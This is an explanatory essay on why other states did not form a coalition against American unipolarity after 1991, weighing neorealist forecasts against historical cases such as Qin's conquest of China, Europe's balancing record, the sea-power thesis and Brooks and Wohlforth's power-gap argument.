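# Why other states failed to balance against American unipolarity after 1991

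## What did theorists expect after 1991, and what happened?

The United States and the Soviet Union had led rival blocs and kept each other in check for more than forty years. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States became the only superpower, and no other state came near it in wealth and arms together. Many scholars of international relations expected the other major states to arm or combine against it, as European states had once combined against Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany. No such coalition formed. Britain, France, Germany and Japan remained American allies. Russia and China objected to much of American policy but made no military alliance to stop it. Scholars still disagree about why, and the disagreement matters beyond this case because a leading theory of international politics appears to imply that a coalition should have formed.

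### States without a common government

In the 1970s the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed neorealism, a theory that explains how states behave mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power among states, and much less by the kind of government each has. Anarchy here means the absence of a government above states, not disorder. A burglary victim can call the police, but a country whose neighbour invades can only appeal to allies or the United Nations, and nobody can make them help.

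Balancing means building up arms or forming alliances to check a stronger or more threatening state. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, uses the usual terms, internal balancing for a state's own build-up and external balancing for alliances. Scholars call it bandwagoning when a state instead aligns with the stronger or more threatening side, for safety or for gain.

Polarity is the number of states in the top class. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, reserve the word "pole" for a state that holds an especially large share of the world's resources and excels in every kind at once: population and territory, raw materials, economy, armed force and competent institutions. By their count the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. Unipolarity, then, is a distribution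 of power in which one state is far stronger than every other, though it does not rule them. Hegemony is something more: dominance by one state that can set and enforce the main rules for the others. A state can have the resources without the obedience. As the political scientist Christopher Layne noted in 2006, Washington had not managed to make either North Korea or Iran halt its nuclear weapons programme. (He calls the United States a hegemon all the same, since he treats hegemony as a matter of degree. Writers in this debate often swap the two words, which causes some confusion.)

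The American lead grew during the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 27 percent, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent, according to Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*. The United States also cut its military budget after the Cold War, but more slowly than the other major powers did. By 2006, according to Ikenberry and colleagues, it produced 27.5 percent of world output and accounted for 46 percent of world military spending, nearly twice what China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain spent together. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the military figure, so the lead in military spending was probably somewhat smaller in the 1990s. Even with the wars, the United States spent about 4 percent of its GDP on the military, compared with an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970.

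### From insecurity to a counter-coalition

The reasoning that led from anarchy to a forecast of resistance has five steps.

1. No higher authority protects states from one another, so any state may one day face an attack.
2. Trust is risky. A government that trusts a neighbour and turns out to be wrong may not survive to correct the mistake.
3. Each state therefore looks to its own strength, and what counts is strength relative to others. An army of half a million is ample next to a neighbour with a hundred thousand soldiers and thin comfort next to one with five million.
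4. A state far stronger than everyone else is a danger even if its present leaders mean well, because leaders change and nobody can hold their successors to a promise.
5. States with the means to do so add to their own arms, or ally with others, until power is roughly even again.

John Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, clearly states the first three steps, and the last two are central to Waltz's position. A balance can form without anyone wanting one. Mearsheimer describes the bipolar order in Europe after 1945 as an accident, in which each superpower worked hard to undermine the other's position there and the contest produced a stable standoff.

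The argument applies only to states strong enough to affect the result, which critics sometimes overlook. After 1991 these were the second-tier powers: China, Russia, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and India. Denmark's failure to arm against America is therefore not evidence for or against the argument. The fifth step is the weakest, and neorealists knew it. Mearsheimer listed several obstacles to forming a coalition: allies try to shift the burden onto each other, some states stay out, hoping their rivals will exhaust themselves, others do not believe they are a target until too late, and diplomacy is slow. If these problems are bad enough, he wrote with Germany's neighbours in the 1930s in mind, states lose faith in balancing and start to bandwagon.

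### What neorealists forecast

Mearsheimer published his article on Europe's future without the superpowers in the summer of 1990, when Soviet troops were still in Eastern Europe. He imagined that the Soviet army would go home, that American and British forces would then have no reason to stay in Germany and would leave too, and that NATO, the American-led military alliance, would survive in name at most. Europe would have four or five major powers (Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy), and each would have to watch all the others. Mearsheimer expected Germany to want nuclear weapons and advised the United States to encourage Germany to acquire them, but to keep them from spreading further. He thought Hungary and Romania might go to war over Transylvania, where some two million Hungarians lived under Romanian rule. He set aside the possibility of a world with a single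 dominant state in a footnote, calling it "not relevant" because he saw no prospect of one.

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the dominant state, with no other country balancing its power. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) concluded from his theory that other countries would do so, alone or together. He named Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China as the candidates. He expected the United States to keep its economic and military lead for "some years to come". He also expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear, because its members had formed it against an enemy that no longer existed.

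In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz reused pages from his 1993 article that called a country's decision not to become a great power "a structural anomaly". Japan had the economy of a great power, lived beside nuclear-armed states, and depended on an American guarantee that it had reason to doubt. Waltz therefore expected it to enlarge its conventional forces and, as memories of the Second World War faded, to build nuclear ones. He thought outside pressure would gradually overcome the obstacles of Japanese public opinion and the postwar constitution.

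Neither man gave a year, but Layne did. *The Unipolar Illusion*, published in 1993 at about the same time as Waltz's article, argued that unipolarity was an interlude that would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. Layne was also arguing against a policy. In March 1992 the *New York Times* had reported on a leaked Pentagon planning draft that made it an American aim to deter potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. Layne thought this strategy futile because American predominance would itself spur new great powers to rise.

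The best-known forecast of continued American dominance came from the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer. In a September 1990 lecture, later an article in *Foreign Affairs*, he announced a "unipolar moment" and put the arrival of equal powers "another generation or so" away. He recalled in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that people at the time took this for wild optimism or American arrogance, since the conventional wisdom expected several great powers to replace the two superpowers. Opinion was already shifting by October 1991, when The Christian Science Monitor's *US Geopolitical Windfall* observed that the Soviet collapse and the American victory over Iraq had cast doubt on the forecasts of multipolarity.

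### The record up to 2010

Mearsheimer's forecast is the hardest to assess because it was conditional on American troops leaving Europe, and they did not leave. At the end of the 1990s the United States still had 100,000 troops in Western Europe. His predictions about a Europe of four or five wary powers therefore went largely untested, and it would be unfair to count the absence of a Hungarian-Romanian war against him. He had also said that a halfway outcome, with smaller forces on both sides, was quite likely.

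One step in John Mearsheimer's argument was tested and proved wrong. He held that the Soviet threat kept NATO together, and that without it the United States was "likely to abandon the Continent". The United States stayed after the threat disappeared. He also thought a united Germany would soon tire of the alliance, but it did not, nor did it seek nuclear weapons. The war in Yugoslavia fits his general pessimism about eastern Europe, but it grew out of the break-up of one state, and the major powers did not fight each other over it.

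Waltz expected NATO to fade away, but it grew from 16 members in 1990 to 28 in 2009. In 2000 he nonetheless maintained that his expectation had come true "in a basic sense", because NATO no longer guaranteed its members against anyone in particular. This is not convincing, since the alliance was recruiting new members. He also attributed his mistake to "an underestimation of America's folly". He argued that Washington kept NATO alive to control European foreign and military policy, and that a state with no rival can indulge itself. That may well explain American behaviour, but it does not explain why European members stayed, when neorealist reasoning gave them cause to escape American control, or why other states wanted to join. Waltz himself describes the Polish and Czech leaders Lech Wałęsa and Václav Havel as "clamoring" to be let in.

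His predictions about new great powers were no more accurate, except for China. In 2006 Germany spent 1.4 percent of its GDP on defence and Japan 1 percent, according to figures that Ikenberry and colleagues collected. Neither had built a nuclear weapon, and the European Union had no significant army. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 to become the second largest in the world, and its later rise is the strongest evidence neorealists now have. In 2006, though, China spent less than a tenth of what the United States did on its armed forces.

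Layne's forecast failed most clearly because he had given dates. In 2006, before his deadline, he wrote of his own forecast and Waltz's, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." In 2009 Ikenberry and colleagues reported broad agreement among scholars that no other power had raised its overall capabilities enough to change its standing. Krauthammer, who had looked mostly at the size of the power gap between the United States and other states, was more accurate.

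A second test of the theory is whether states tried to balance at all. New great powers take decades to grow, so a forecaster could be wrong about the date but right about how states were behaving. The theory does worse on this test, because the evidence from the 1990s mostly shows states doing the opposite. The second-tier powers cut their military spending faster than the United States did, even as the American lead widened. Waltz himself records that in July 1990 the main European members of NATO announced large cuts in their forces without waiting for the alliance's plans. He offers this as a sign that NATO was hollowing out, but it is at least as good a sign that these governments saw nothing to balance against. They were reacting to the end of the old threat, and the resulting imbalance did not lead them to replace the forces they gave up.

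### Waltz's defence and Layne's second thoughts

By 2000, Waltz had to explain why states had done so little to balance against the United States. He still maintained that unipolarity is the least durable international arrangement, and he gave two reasons.

Kenneth Waltz argued that when no other state can check the leading state, it takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself in the long run. The Soviet threat had disciplined American policy during the Cold War, and he expected policy to become erratic without it. He quoted General Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American officer, who complained in 1991 that he was running out of enemies: "I'm down to Castro and Kim Il Sung." Waltz's example was Bosnia, where he thought the United States failed to act for years, then acted because a presidential election was coming and its leadership in Europe was in question, although its own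 safety was never at stake.

Waltz's other reason was the fourth step of the argument above, that weaker states will worry about what the leading state may do later even if it behaves with moderation. He was willing to grant that American intentions were good, but thought this made little difference because the United States had often intervened in Central America with good intentions.

Kenneth Waltz argued that the response was slow because the Cold War left only one great power, whereas earlier great wars had left several that could quickly form a new balance. William Wohlforth had gone further the year before, arguing that the gap in power itself made balancing prohibitively costly. Waltz thought neorealism could predict that a new balance would form but not how long it would take, because the timing depends on how particular governments respond to pressure, and the theory explains only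 the pressure. He added that neorealism had never implied that states always balance, or even usually do, and he called rejecting the theory by counting cases of bandwagoning "the numerical fallacy".

Waltz's argument is partly fair, since a geologist can be right that a fault will slip without knowing the year. But a few pages after explaining that theory cannot supply a date, Waltz wrote that multipolarity was "developing before our eyes" and remarked that signs of vindication seldom appear so promptly. If the early signs of balancing in the 1990s supported the theory, then their absence ten years later counted against it.

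In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that the forecast had failed but kept the reasoning behind it. He thought neorealists had made three errors. They had overlooked that second-tier powers feel pressure to align with the United States and to balance against it at the same time. They had missed the internal troubles of Russia, China, Germany and Japan, which left no state able to take the Soviet Union's place. And they had not seen that it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than to stop one that is still rising. The third point seems the most important, because the classic coalitions formed against states that were still seeking dominance, whereas in 1991 the United States was ahead before anyone could organise.

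Layne also distinguished between whether a new distribution of power has appeared and whether states are trying to create one. The distinction is a good one, and the military budgets of the 1990s are already evidence on the second question. Layne argued that some American allies were making such efforts through "leash-slipping", building up forces so they could conduct their own foreign policy, even though they did not fear an American attack. That may be so, but the original argument was that fear for survival would lead states to arm and form alliances. A French or German wish for more independence is a much milder motive, and counting it as balancing makes the theory easier to confirm mainly because the theory then claims less.

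### Can a prediction without a date fail?

Taken literally, the prediction that a balance will return one day cannot be proved wrong, because however long unipolarity lasts, it could still end later. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a later article, Layne granted that American hegemony had been more than momentary but held that those who expected it to last were still mistaken. He may be right, but a forecaster who can always move the date is no longer testing the theory against evidence. Mearsheimer had set a stricter standard in 1990, when he wrote that predictions of events soon to unfold offer "the best tests of social science theories".

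Still, a prediction without a date usually implies how soon the change should come, and that can be tested. Suppose that unipolarity had the same chance of ending in each year after 1991. If that chance was 10 percent, the probability of its lasting the nineteen years to 2010 was about 14 percent. If the chance was 2 percent, the probability was about 68 percent. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely in 1991 should have favoured the lower one by about five to one in 2010. The survival of unipolarity until then was therefore strong evidence against a brief interlude, but hardly counted at all against a slow return to balance. The real chance was surely not constant, but no reasonable variation would make the prediction of a brief interlude fit the evidence.

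Waltz's description of unipolarity as "least durable" can also be tested, because it compares unipolarity with other systems. The bipolar world lasted roughly 45 years. If unipolarity lasted longer than that, into the second half of the 2030s, the ranking would be false for the only modern examples of each. With only two examples, a defender could still attribute the result to luck.

Better evidence would come from what governments do. It would count against the theory if states that can afford to arm, and don't need American protection, saw the American lead grow and didn't raise their military spending. It would count more heavily against the theory if they gave the size of that lead little weight when choosing partners. American folly, the weakness of potential rivals and American suppression of them may each truly explain a delay, but theorists have to say in advance when these explanations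 will stop applying, because otherwise they could be used to explain any outcome.

The rise of a new great power would not by itself confirm Waltz's theory. He expected China to become one "even without trying very hard", simply by staying united and growing at 7 to 9 percent a year. This would make his forecast of a new balance true, but it would be little evidence that fear of unchecked power was the cause, as his theory holds. Stronger evidence would be China arming specifically against American forces and other capable states siding with it. If China closed the gap while Japan, India and the Europeans moved closer to the United States, a neorealist could reply that they feared the nearer power more. But that would explain their choices by nearness and fear, not by the size of the American lead, on which the forecast was based.

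## How often have dominant states been balanced in the past?

The absence of a coalition after 1991 is a puzzle only if dominant states usually faced one in the past. Neorealists believed that they had. Layne described it as a "seemingly ironclad rule of modern international history" that hegemons provoke the other great powers and lose to them. The rule rests on European wars in which coalitions fought the Habsburgs, Louis XIV's France, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. Waltz extended the claim to all of history, writing in 1993 that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

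### Two thousand years outside modern Europe

William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six other scholars tested that claim in a 2007 article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007). *The Balance of Power in World History* explains that they left out modern Europe because theorists had devised balance-of-power theory to explain it, so European evidence could not show that the theory holds anywhere else. Evidence from the years since 1991 was too recent to settle anything.

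The team therefore carried out eight case studies spanning more than two thousand years. They looked at Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, China before 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900, when China was the leading power.

Much of the result depends on the coding. The team treated states as one system if each had to reckon with what the others might do. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and classed a system as hierarchical once a single state dominated most of it. They sensibly did not require a universal empire, since even Rome had neighbours outside its control, from the tribes of Scotland to the Parthian Empire. If that made the Roman world "anarchic", every system would count as anarchic.

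The test for balancing was stricter. A state counted as balancing only if it acted to stop a power that might dominate the whole system. Siding with that power against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning.

They also gave the theory a better chance by judging behaviour separately from outcomes. On outcomes alone they would have rejected it at once, because "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The article concluded that the findings contradict any theory that international systems tend towards balance.

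Eight cases are a small sample, and great empires attract more historians than long stalemates do. A better check is to code one region at fixed intervals, whatever was happening there. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, did this every 25 years, which gives about 115 readings. He used the same seven-value scale for the ancient Middle East in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*. In the Far East he found no normal condition, whether multipolarity, hegemony or universal empire. Different arrangements lasted for long stretches at different times. His earlier data on India had suggested the same. So Waltz's generalisation fails, but the evidence doesn't support the opposite one, that hegemony is the normal outcome.

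### How Qin defeated six rivals

China in the Warring States period is a clear case of failed balancing. Seven large states with professional diplomats and mass armies competed for survival, and in 221 BC one of them, Qin, finished conquering the other six. Qin would have seemed an unlikely winner in the early fourth century BC, when it was a poor western state that had lost land to its neighbour Wei.

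Qin first reformed at home, where from 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, conscripted peasants, put appointed officials in charge of counties, and gave rank and land to soldiers who brought back enemy heads. Qin could then raise larger armies and could tax and recruit from the land it took, so each conquest helped supply the next. Neorealists expect rivals to copy such reforms. Some did so in part, and Wei had begun similar reforms before Qin. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that such reforms hurt powerful people inside the state, who then resist them.

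The other states saw the danger and formed coalitions. Five of them marched on Qin in 318 BC and lost. Qi, Han and Wei attacked together in 298 BC and eventually forced Qin to give back some land. Chinese strategists called this policy the "vertical" alliance, because it ran north to south across Qin's front, and they called Qin's separate deals with single states "horizontal". Some of those deals were fraudulent. In 313 BC, according to the traditional account, a Qin envoy promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he would break with Qi, but after the king did so, the envoy said he had offered only six *li*.

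The worst mistake came in 284 BC, when Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei invaded Qi with Qin's help and ruined it. Qi was the strongest state in the east and had frightened its neighbours by annexing the smaller state of Song. The invasion succeeded in balancing against Qi, but it broke the one state that might have matched Qin. According to Kaufman and colleagues, this is a general problem where several states could become dominant, because a move against one may make it easier for another to dominate.

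Qin afterwards adopted a policy of befriending distant states and attacking near ones. In 260 BC it destroyed Zhao's main army at Changping, after Qi had refused to send Zhao grain. Coalitions beat Qin twice more in the next fifteen years, but the last coalition failed in 241 BC, and from 230 BC Qin took its rivals one at a time. Qi, which had kept out of the fighting for decades, fell last. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, reported that Qi's chief minister had been in Qin's pay.

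Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the project's study of China, stresses this ability to divide opponents. If Qin was stopped, all six states would be safer whether or not they had fought, so each was tempted to leave the fighting to another. An ambitious state can strengthen that temptation with bribes and promises, and it has most to gain from doing so when its opponents most need a coalition.

### Failed coalitions and missing ones

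Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni challenged the team's conclusions in a 2009 comment, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, and the team published a reply. Whether the ancient evidence refutes balance-of-power theory depends largely on what one takes the theory to predict.

If balance-of-power theory predicts only that states will try to stop a potential hegemon, the Chinese case partly supports it. Qin's neighbours repeatedly combined against it over nearly eighty years. The system's long survival also gives the theory some support. Chinese states competed from 770 to 221 BC before one absorbed the rest, which is slightly longer than the European system has existed since 1495. Whether ancient China counts as a success for balancing depends on whether a historian gives more weight to how long the system lasted or to how it ended.

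But Waltz and others had also predicted outcomes, and Kaufman and colleagues have the stronger argument about those. Rebels inside the empire brought down the Qin dynasty in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty reunited China within a few years, and a lasting balance did not return. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon allowed that someone might rescue a weak version of the theory, but advised realists to treat balancing as something to explain and not as the expected result.

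This evidence makes lasting dominance by one state look much less strange, but it only partly helps explain the American case. Qin's rivals formed coalitions that failed, whereas the second-tier powers after 1991 formed none. Bribery, free-riding and bad luck can explain why a coalition loses, but they are less convincing as reasons why nobody formed one, particularly among rich states with long experience of working together.

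The project also suggests that Europe was different because new powers, above all Russia and later the United States, kept entering from the edges and opposing whichever state was close to dominance. By 1991 the international system covered the whole planet, so no outside power remained to enter it.

### Europe's one-third threshold

Europe remains the best case for the theory, and the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tried to measure how strong that case is. Their 2005 study, *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999*, compared the leading state's share of total military capabilities with the alliances that other great powers made against it. They found a strong tendency to balance once that share reached a third. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, add that great powers did not systematically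 balance against leading states with a smaller share. This rule, under which being the strongest state is not enough to provoke a coalition, is narrower and more believable than Layne's or Waltz's.

Even in Europe, the record of balancing is mixed. In *Balancing, Stability, and War*, Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argued that states did not balance against Napoleon, although he endangered the system as much as the Soviet Union later did. Much of the diplomatic record supports this view. Prussia stayed out when Austria and Russia fought France in 1805, and Austria stayed out when Prussia fought in 1806. The tsar became Napoleon's ally in 1807. Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, and the great powers all fought him together only after that campaign had wrecked his army. But coalitions of two or three powers formed repeatedly in those years, so whether states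 balanced against Napoleon depends on whether partial coalitions count as balancing.

Britain, the dominant sea power of the age, was in most of those coalitions and paid for several of them. The historian S. C. M. Paine notes in *By Land or by Sea* (2025) that nearly every country in Europe suffered extensive war damage while the British economy came through unscathed. The continental powers mostly took British money and fought France, though they might have been expected to worry about a state in Britain's position.

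### Why a navy alarms others less

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares great-power alliances over five centuries with the concentration of naval power. It finds that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when that power was more dominant. Great powers also allied with it more often than against it, and in larger groups. The general tendency is the reverse of the one on land, though there are exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain.

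Levy and Thompson's explanation starts from the premise that governments most fear losing territory or being overthrown. A fleet can blockade ports and seize colonies, but only an army can occupy an inland capital such as Vienna and install a new regime. In August 1914 Britain had the world's largest navy but could immediately send only about 100,000 men to the continent, while Germany mobilised more than three million. Levy and Thompson quote the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". He answered that only militarism encroached on people's social and political freedom.

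Sea powers also tend to have different aims. They build navies mainly to protect and expand trade, and they can dominate a market without governing the people who buy and sell in it. Other states may resent the terms, but Levy and Thompson think this resentment is minor compared with the fear of invasion. A distant naval power can even be useful to a state that fears its neighbour. Britain's main aim on the continent was to prevent any one state from controlling it, and most continental governments wanted the same.

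All this applies only to relations among great powers. China, a weaker state, had good reason to fear British warships in the 1840s. Levy and Thompson also expect sea powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, because sea powers compete for the same trade routes.

### Blagden's objections

David Blagden, in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal *International Security*, questioned whether navies were the cause. Water separates both Britain and the United States from the other great powers. It keeps invaders out, but it also makes it hard for an island state to land its own army abroad, so other states might fear such a state less, whatever forces it builds.

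Two cases help to separate these explanations. The Dutch Republic was a leading sea power with an exposed land frontier. When France and England attacked it in 1672, Brandenburg, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor helped it. Imperial Japan was an island state with a large army, and it conquered much of China and South-East Asia. Both cases suggest that the kind of force a state builds matters apart from its location. They hardly prove it, because the Dutch gained allies largely through fear of Louis XIV. Water also had no consistent effect in the ancient cases. Kaufman and colleagues found that the Aegean hampered Persia's expansion into Greece, while Rome moved its armies across the whole Mediterranean.

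Blagden also objected that Levy and Thompson had left out internal balancing. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 were aimed at Britain and required no ally. Levy and Thompson can fairly answer that they asked only whether states *ally* against the leading global power, as their subtitle says. But then their results cannot show that leading sea powers go unopposed.

His point about cost seems the most serious. A state needs a fleet to match the leader's if it wants to command the oceans, but it can keep the leader away from its own coast with mines, submarines and shore-based missiles, which are far cheaper. If each state can defend itself this way, few will need allies, and coalitions will be rare even if every state is afraid. The absence of a coalition would then be weak evidence that other states felt safe.

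Levy and Thompson defended their thesis in the exchange, and one of their findings holds up well against this objection. Cheap coastal defence can explain why a state would stand alone, but not why great powers joined the leading sea power more often than they combined against it.

### A leader on land and at sea

The United States after 1991 fits both patterns, though they imply opposite responses from other states. In Ikenberry and colleagues' figures for 2006, it accounted for close to two-thirds of the combined military spending of seven major powers. Spending is only a rough measure of military capabilities, but this share is far above the one-third at which European states used to combine. Under the European rule, other great powers should already have formed a coalition against the United States, whereas under the naval rule they should have preferred to be on its side, as most of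 them did.

Levy and Thompson argue that states seldom form coalitions against the leading naval power, so the lack of one against the United States does not puzzle them. Their argument is strongest on geography, since no second-tier power had a land border with the United States, and the American troops in Germany and Japan had the host governments' consent.

Levy and Thompson's argument about sea powers fits the United States less well on military force. They say that governments fear large armies because these can invade a country and remove its government, which sea powers are less able to do. But the United States shipped about half a million troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq and removed its government. In this respect it looked more like Rome than like nineteenth-century Britain. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*,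 likewise argue that naval mobility lets a state intervene far from home, which can make conflict more likely. Iraq was not a great power, and invading Russia or China would have been much riskier, not least because both had nuclear weapons. Still, their governments had little reason to assume that a sea power lacks the means to overthrow other governments.

Distance also does not explain why the second-tier powers responded differently to the United States. Germany, Japan and China were all an ocean away from it, and the Pacific was as wide for Japan as for China. Yet Germany and Japan kept their alliances with Washington, while China built up forces to keep the American navy away from its coast.

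## Was American power too great to balance?

William Wohlforth had a simpler explanation than sea power or distance. He argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the other powers could not have matched the United States even if they had wanted to. Most scholars at the time expected unipolarity to be short and dangerous, but he expected it to be lasting and peaceful. He thought the main threat to it was that the United States might stop involving itself abroad. He then developed the argument with Stephen Brooks, first in a short version for general readers, *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), and then in full in *World Out of Balance* (2008).

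They asked whether the distribution of power alone would have prevented a coalition, deliberately leaving out nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and anything else that might make states less inclined to resist. If they are right that it would have, the absence of a coalition needs no other explanation.

### A lead in every kind of power

Earlier leading states had been strong in some ways and weak in others. Nineteenth-century Britain had the most trade and the best navy, but France and Russia both spent more on their forces and had more soldiers. In the early 1870s Britain and the United States each produced 24 percent of the combined output of the six leading powers. At the start of the Cold War the United States led in wealth, ships and aircraft, but the Soviet army was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia.

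After 1991 the United States led in all of these at once. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, it had 46 percent of the combined output of the seven major powers in 2006. Its share of their military spending had grown from 47 percent in 1991 to about two-thirds. Its lead was larger still in military research, which largely determines what weapons a state will have twenty years later. In 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. The historian Paul Kennedy, who had compiled military figures for the past 500 years, wrote in 2002 that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power".

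The breadth of the American lead matters because other states can more easily offset a leader that is strong in only one area. The Soviet Union competed with NATO mainly in conventional land forces, and NATO's members were far richer. A coalition against the United States would have had no comparable advantage.

### Why a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members

Alliances also waste strength, because partners disagree about who should lead, who should pay and which danger comes first, and each gives up some freedom to act alone. NATO coped during the Cold War because the United States was strong enough to settle disputes and make up for members who paid too little. A coalition such as China, Russia, Germany and Japan would have had no obvious leader, and Washington could have offered any of them a separate deal.

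Another obstacle to balancing is free-riding, which economists call a collective-action problem. Like Qin's rivals, governments are tempted to leave the fighting to one another, and if enough of them do, no coalition forms.

In a chapter of Ikenberry's volume, Wohlforth uses the wars against Napoleon to show how hard balancing is. By May 1811 five coalitions had failed, and Russia was still working with France, partly because it had designs on the Ottoman Empire that Britain opposed. The other powers did not all combine until France looked beatable. Wohlforth concludes that governments balance when they think they can do so without sacrificing too much, and that this happens less often than theorists assume.

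The odds of balancing depend on the size of the lead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a leader has 100 units of power and five other states have 35, 25, 20, 15 and 15, for a total of 110. If even one of the two weakest stays out, the coalition has only 95 units, so all five must join to match the leader. If each state has a 0.8 probability of joining, whatever the others do, the probability that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The table gives the same calculation for leaders of other sizes.

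| Leader's units | Leader's share of all power | Who can stay out | Chance of a large enough coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | any two states, and some groups of three | 96% |
| 70 | 39% | any one state, and some pairs | 84% |
| 90 | 45% | any one of the three weakest | 57% |
| 100 | 48% | nobody | 33% |
| 120 | 52% | no coalition suffices | 0% |

The other five states have the same strength and willingness to join in every row. The chance falls only because more of them must join to match the leader. If quarrels reduce the partners' combined strength by a tenth, from 110 units to 99, they cannot match a leader with 100 even if all of them join.

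The least realistic assumption is that each state decides without regard to the others. Governments watch one another, and Brooks and Wohlforth pass over how this affects the argument. Free-riding is most tempting when a coalition has members to spare. When a coalition needs every member, a state that stays out gains nothing, because the coalition fails without it. Such a state has more reason to worry that the others will not join and that it will face the leader almost alone. A larger American lead should therefore have reduced free-riding and increased mistrust. The result may well be the same, but allies can reduce mistrust through treaties, joint planning and shared bases, all of which the Europeans had used for decades.

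### Neighbours react first

A state that arms against a distant leader threatens its neighbours long before it threatens the leader. All the potential challengers to the United States lay in or around Europe and Asia, close to one another, while America's neighbours were weak and friendly. If Japan had built forces to rival America's, China would have had to respond first, and if China had done so, Japan and India would have been the first to worry. The neighbours could then arm themselves or move closer to Washington, and either would leave the challenger worse off.

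This seems to have happened to China on a small scale. Brooks and Wohlforth cite Avery Goldstein, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, who found that in the mid-1990s Chinese leaders saw that their country's growth and its assertiveness in territorial disputes had alarmed South-East Asia. They also saw Washington renewing its Cold War alliances with Japan and Australia, and feared that this was the start of an effort to contain China. Knowing that their armed forces were far behind, they began to avoid any direct challenge to the United States. This is the best evidence for the power-gap explanation, because it concerns China's reasons for restraint and not just the restraint itself.

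The members of the European Union could have avoided the problem of rival neighbours by acting as one state. Their combined economy was larger than America's by 2006. But all 27 governments had to agree to any decision on defence, and in 2002 the Union was struggling to put together a force of 60,000 for peacekeeping and similar tasks. To compete with the United States, its members would have had to hand control of their armies to a central authority, giving up much of the independence that balancing is supposed to protect.

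Even a state with no difficult neighbours would have found it hard to catch up alone. Germany and Japan had designed their armed forces and arms industries for fighting alongside the Americans. Reversing this would have taken decades, during which the United States could have raised its military spending back towards Cold War levels.

### Fiammenghi's curve

Balance-of-power theorists usually assume that the stronger a state becomes, the more resistance it meets. Brooks and Wohlforth accept this for a state that is still rising, but they argue that once its dominance is established, further gains make resistance less likely. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) plots a state's chance of survival against its share of all capabilities, as a curve that rises, falls and then rises again.

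At first, more power makes a weak state safer. It becomes a more useful ally and a more dangerous enemy, and its rivals do not yet think it worth combining against. Its security starts to fall once it holds roughly a third of all capabilities, a figure Fiammenghi takes from Levy and Thompson's work on Europe. By then the state's allies feel safe from their common enemies and begin to worry about its control over them. Some leave, and neutral states start to take sides. Germany was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887 but less secure, because Bismarck's network of agreements had gone and Britain, France and Russia had settled their differences.

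The curve turns up again where opposition becomes hopeless. In principle, this happens once the leader holds more than half of all capabilities, because the other states combined are then weaker. Fiammenghi lowers the threshold to about 45 percent because alliances lose some of their strength to friction. His figure implies that the rivals lose nearly a fifth of their strength this way, since a leader with 45 percent could just hold off rivals with 55 percent.

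If the curve is right, the United States should have met resistance as its power grew. Fiammenghi replies that it did, from the Soviet Union, which roughly matched it for decades. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States passed the second turning point without a fight. This is plausible, and it fits Layne's point that nobody had time to organise.

The last part of the curve, where Fiammenghi expects states that cannot resist to bandwagon, is less convincing. Simms's (2011) *Introduction* to a symposium on Brooks and Wohlforth's book presents several critics, including the political scientist Erik Voeten, who draws a different conclusion. A state that cannot affect the balance of power has no reason to resist or help the leader for the sake of the balance, so it can follow its own short-term interests. Russia and China behaved more like this in the 1990s, cooperating with Washington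 when it suited them and complaining when it did not.

### Is there really a threshold?

The case for a threshold above which balancing stops would be more persuasive if someone had stated it before the Soviet collapse, but nobody did. Wohlforth published his argument eight years after the collapse and Fiammenghi twenty years after. The figure of 45 percent comes from William Thompson's *On Global War* (1988), but Fiammenghi reports that Thompson used it to describe a nearly unipolar system, not the point at which balancing stops. Fiammenghi also admits that the numbers are rough.

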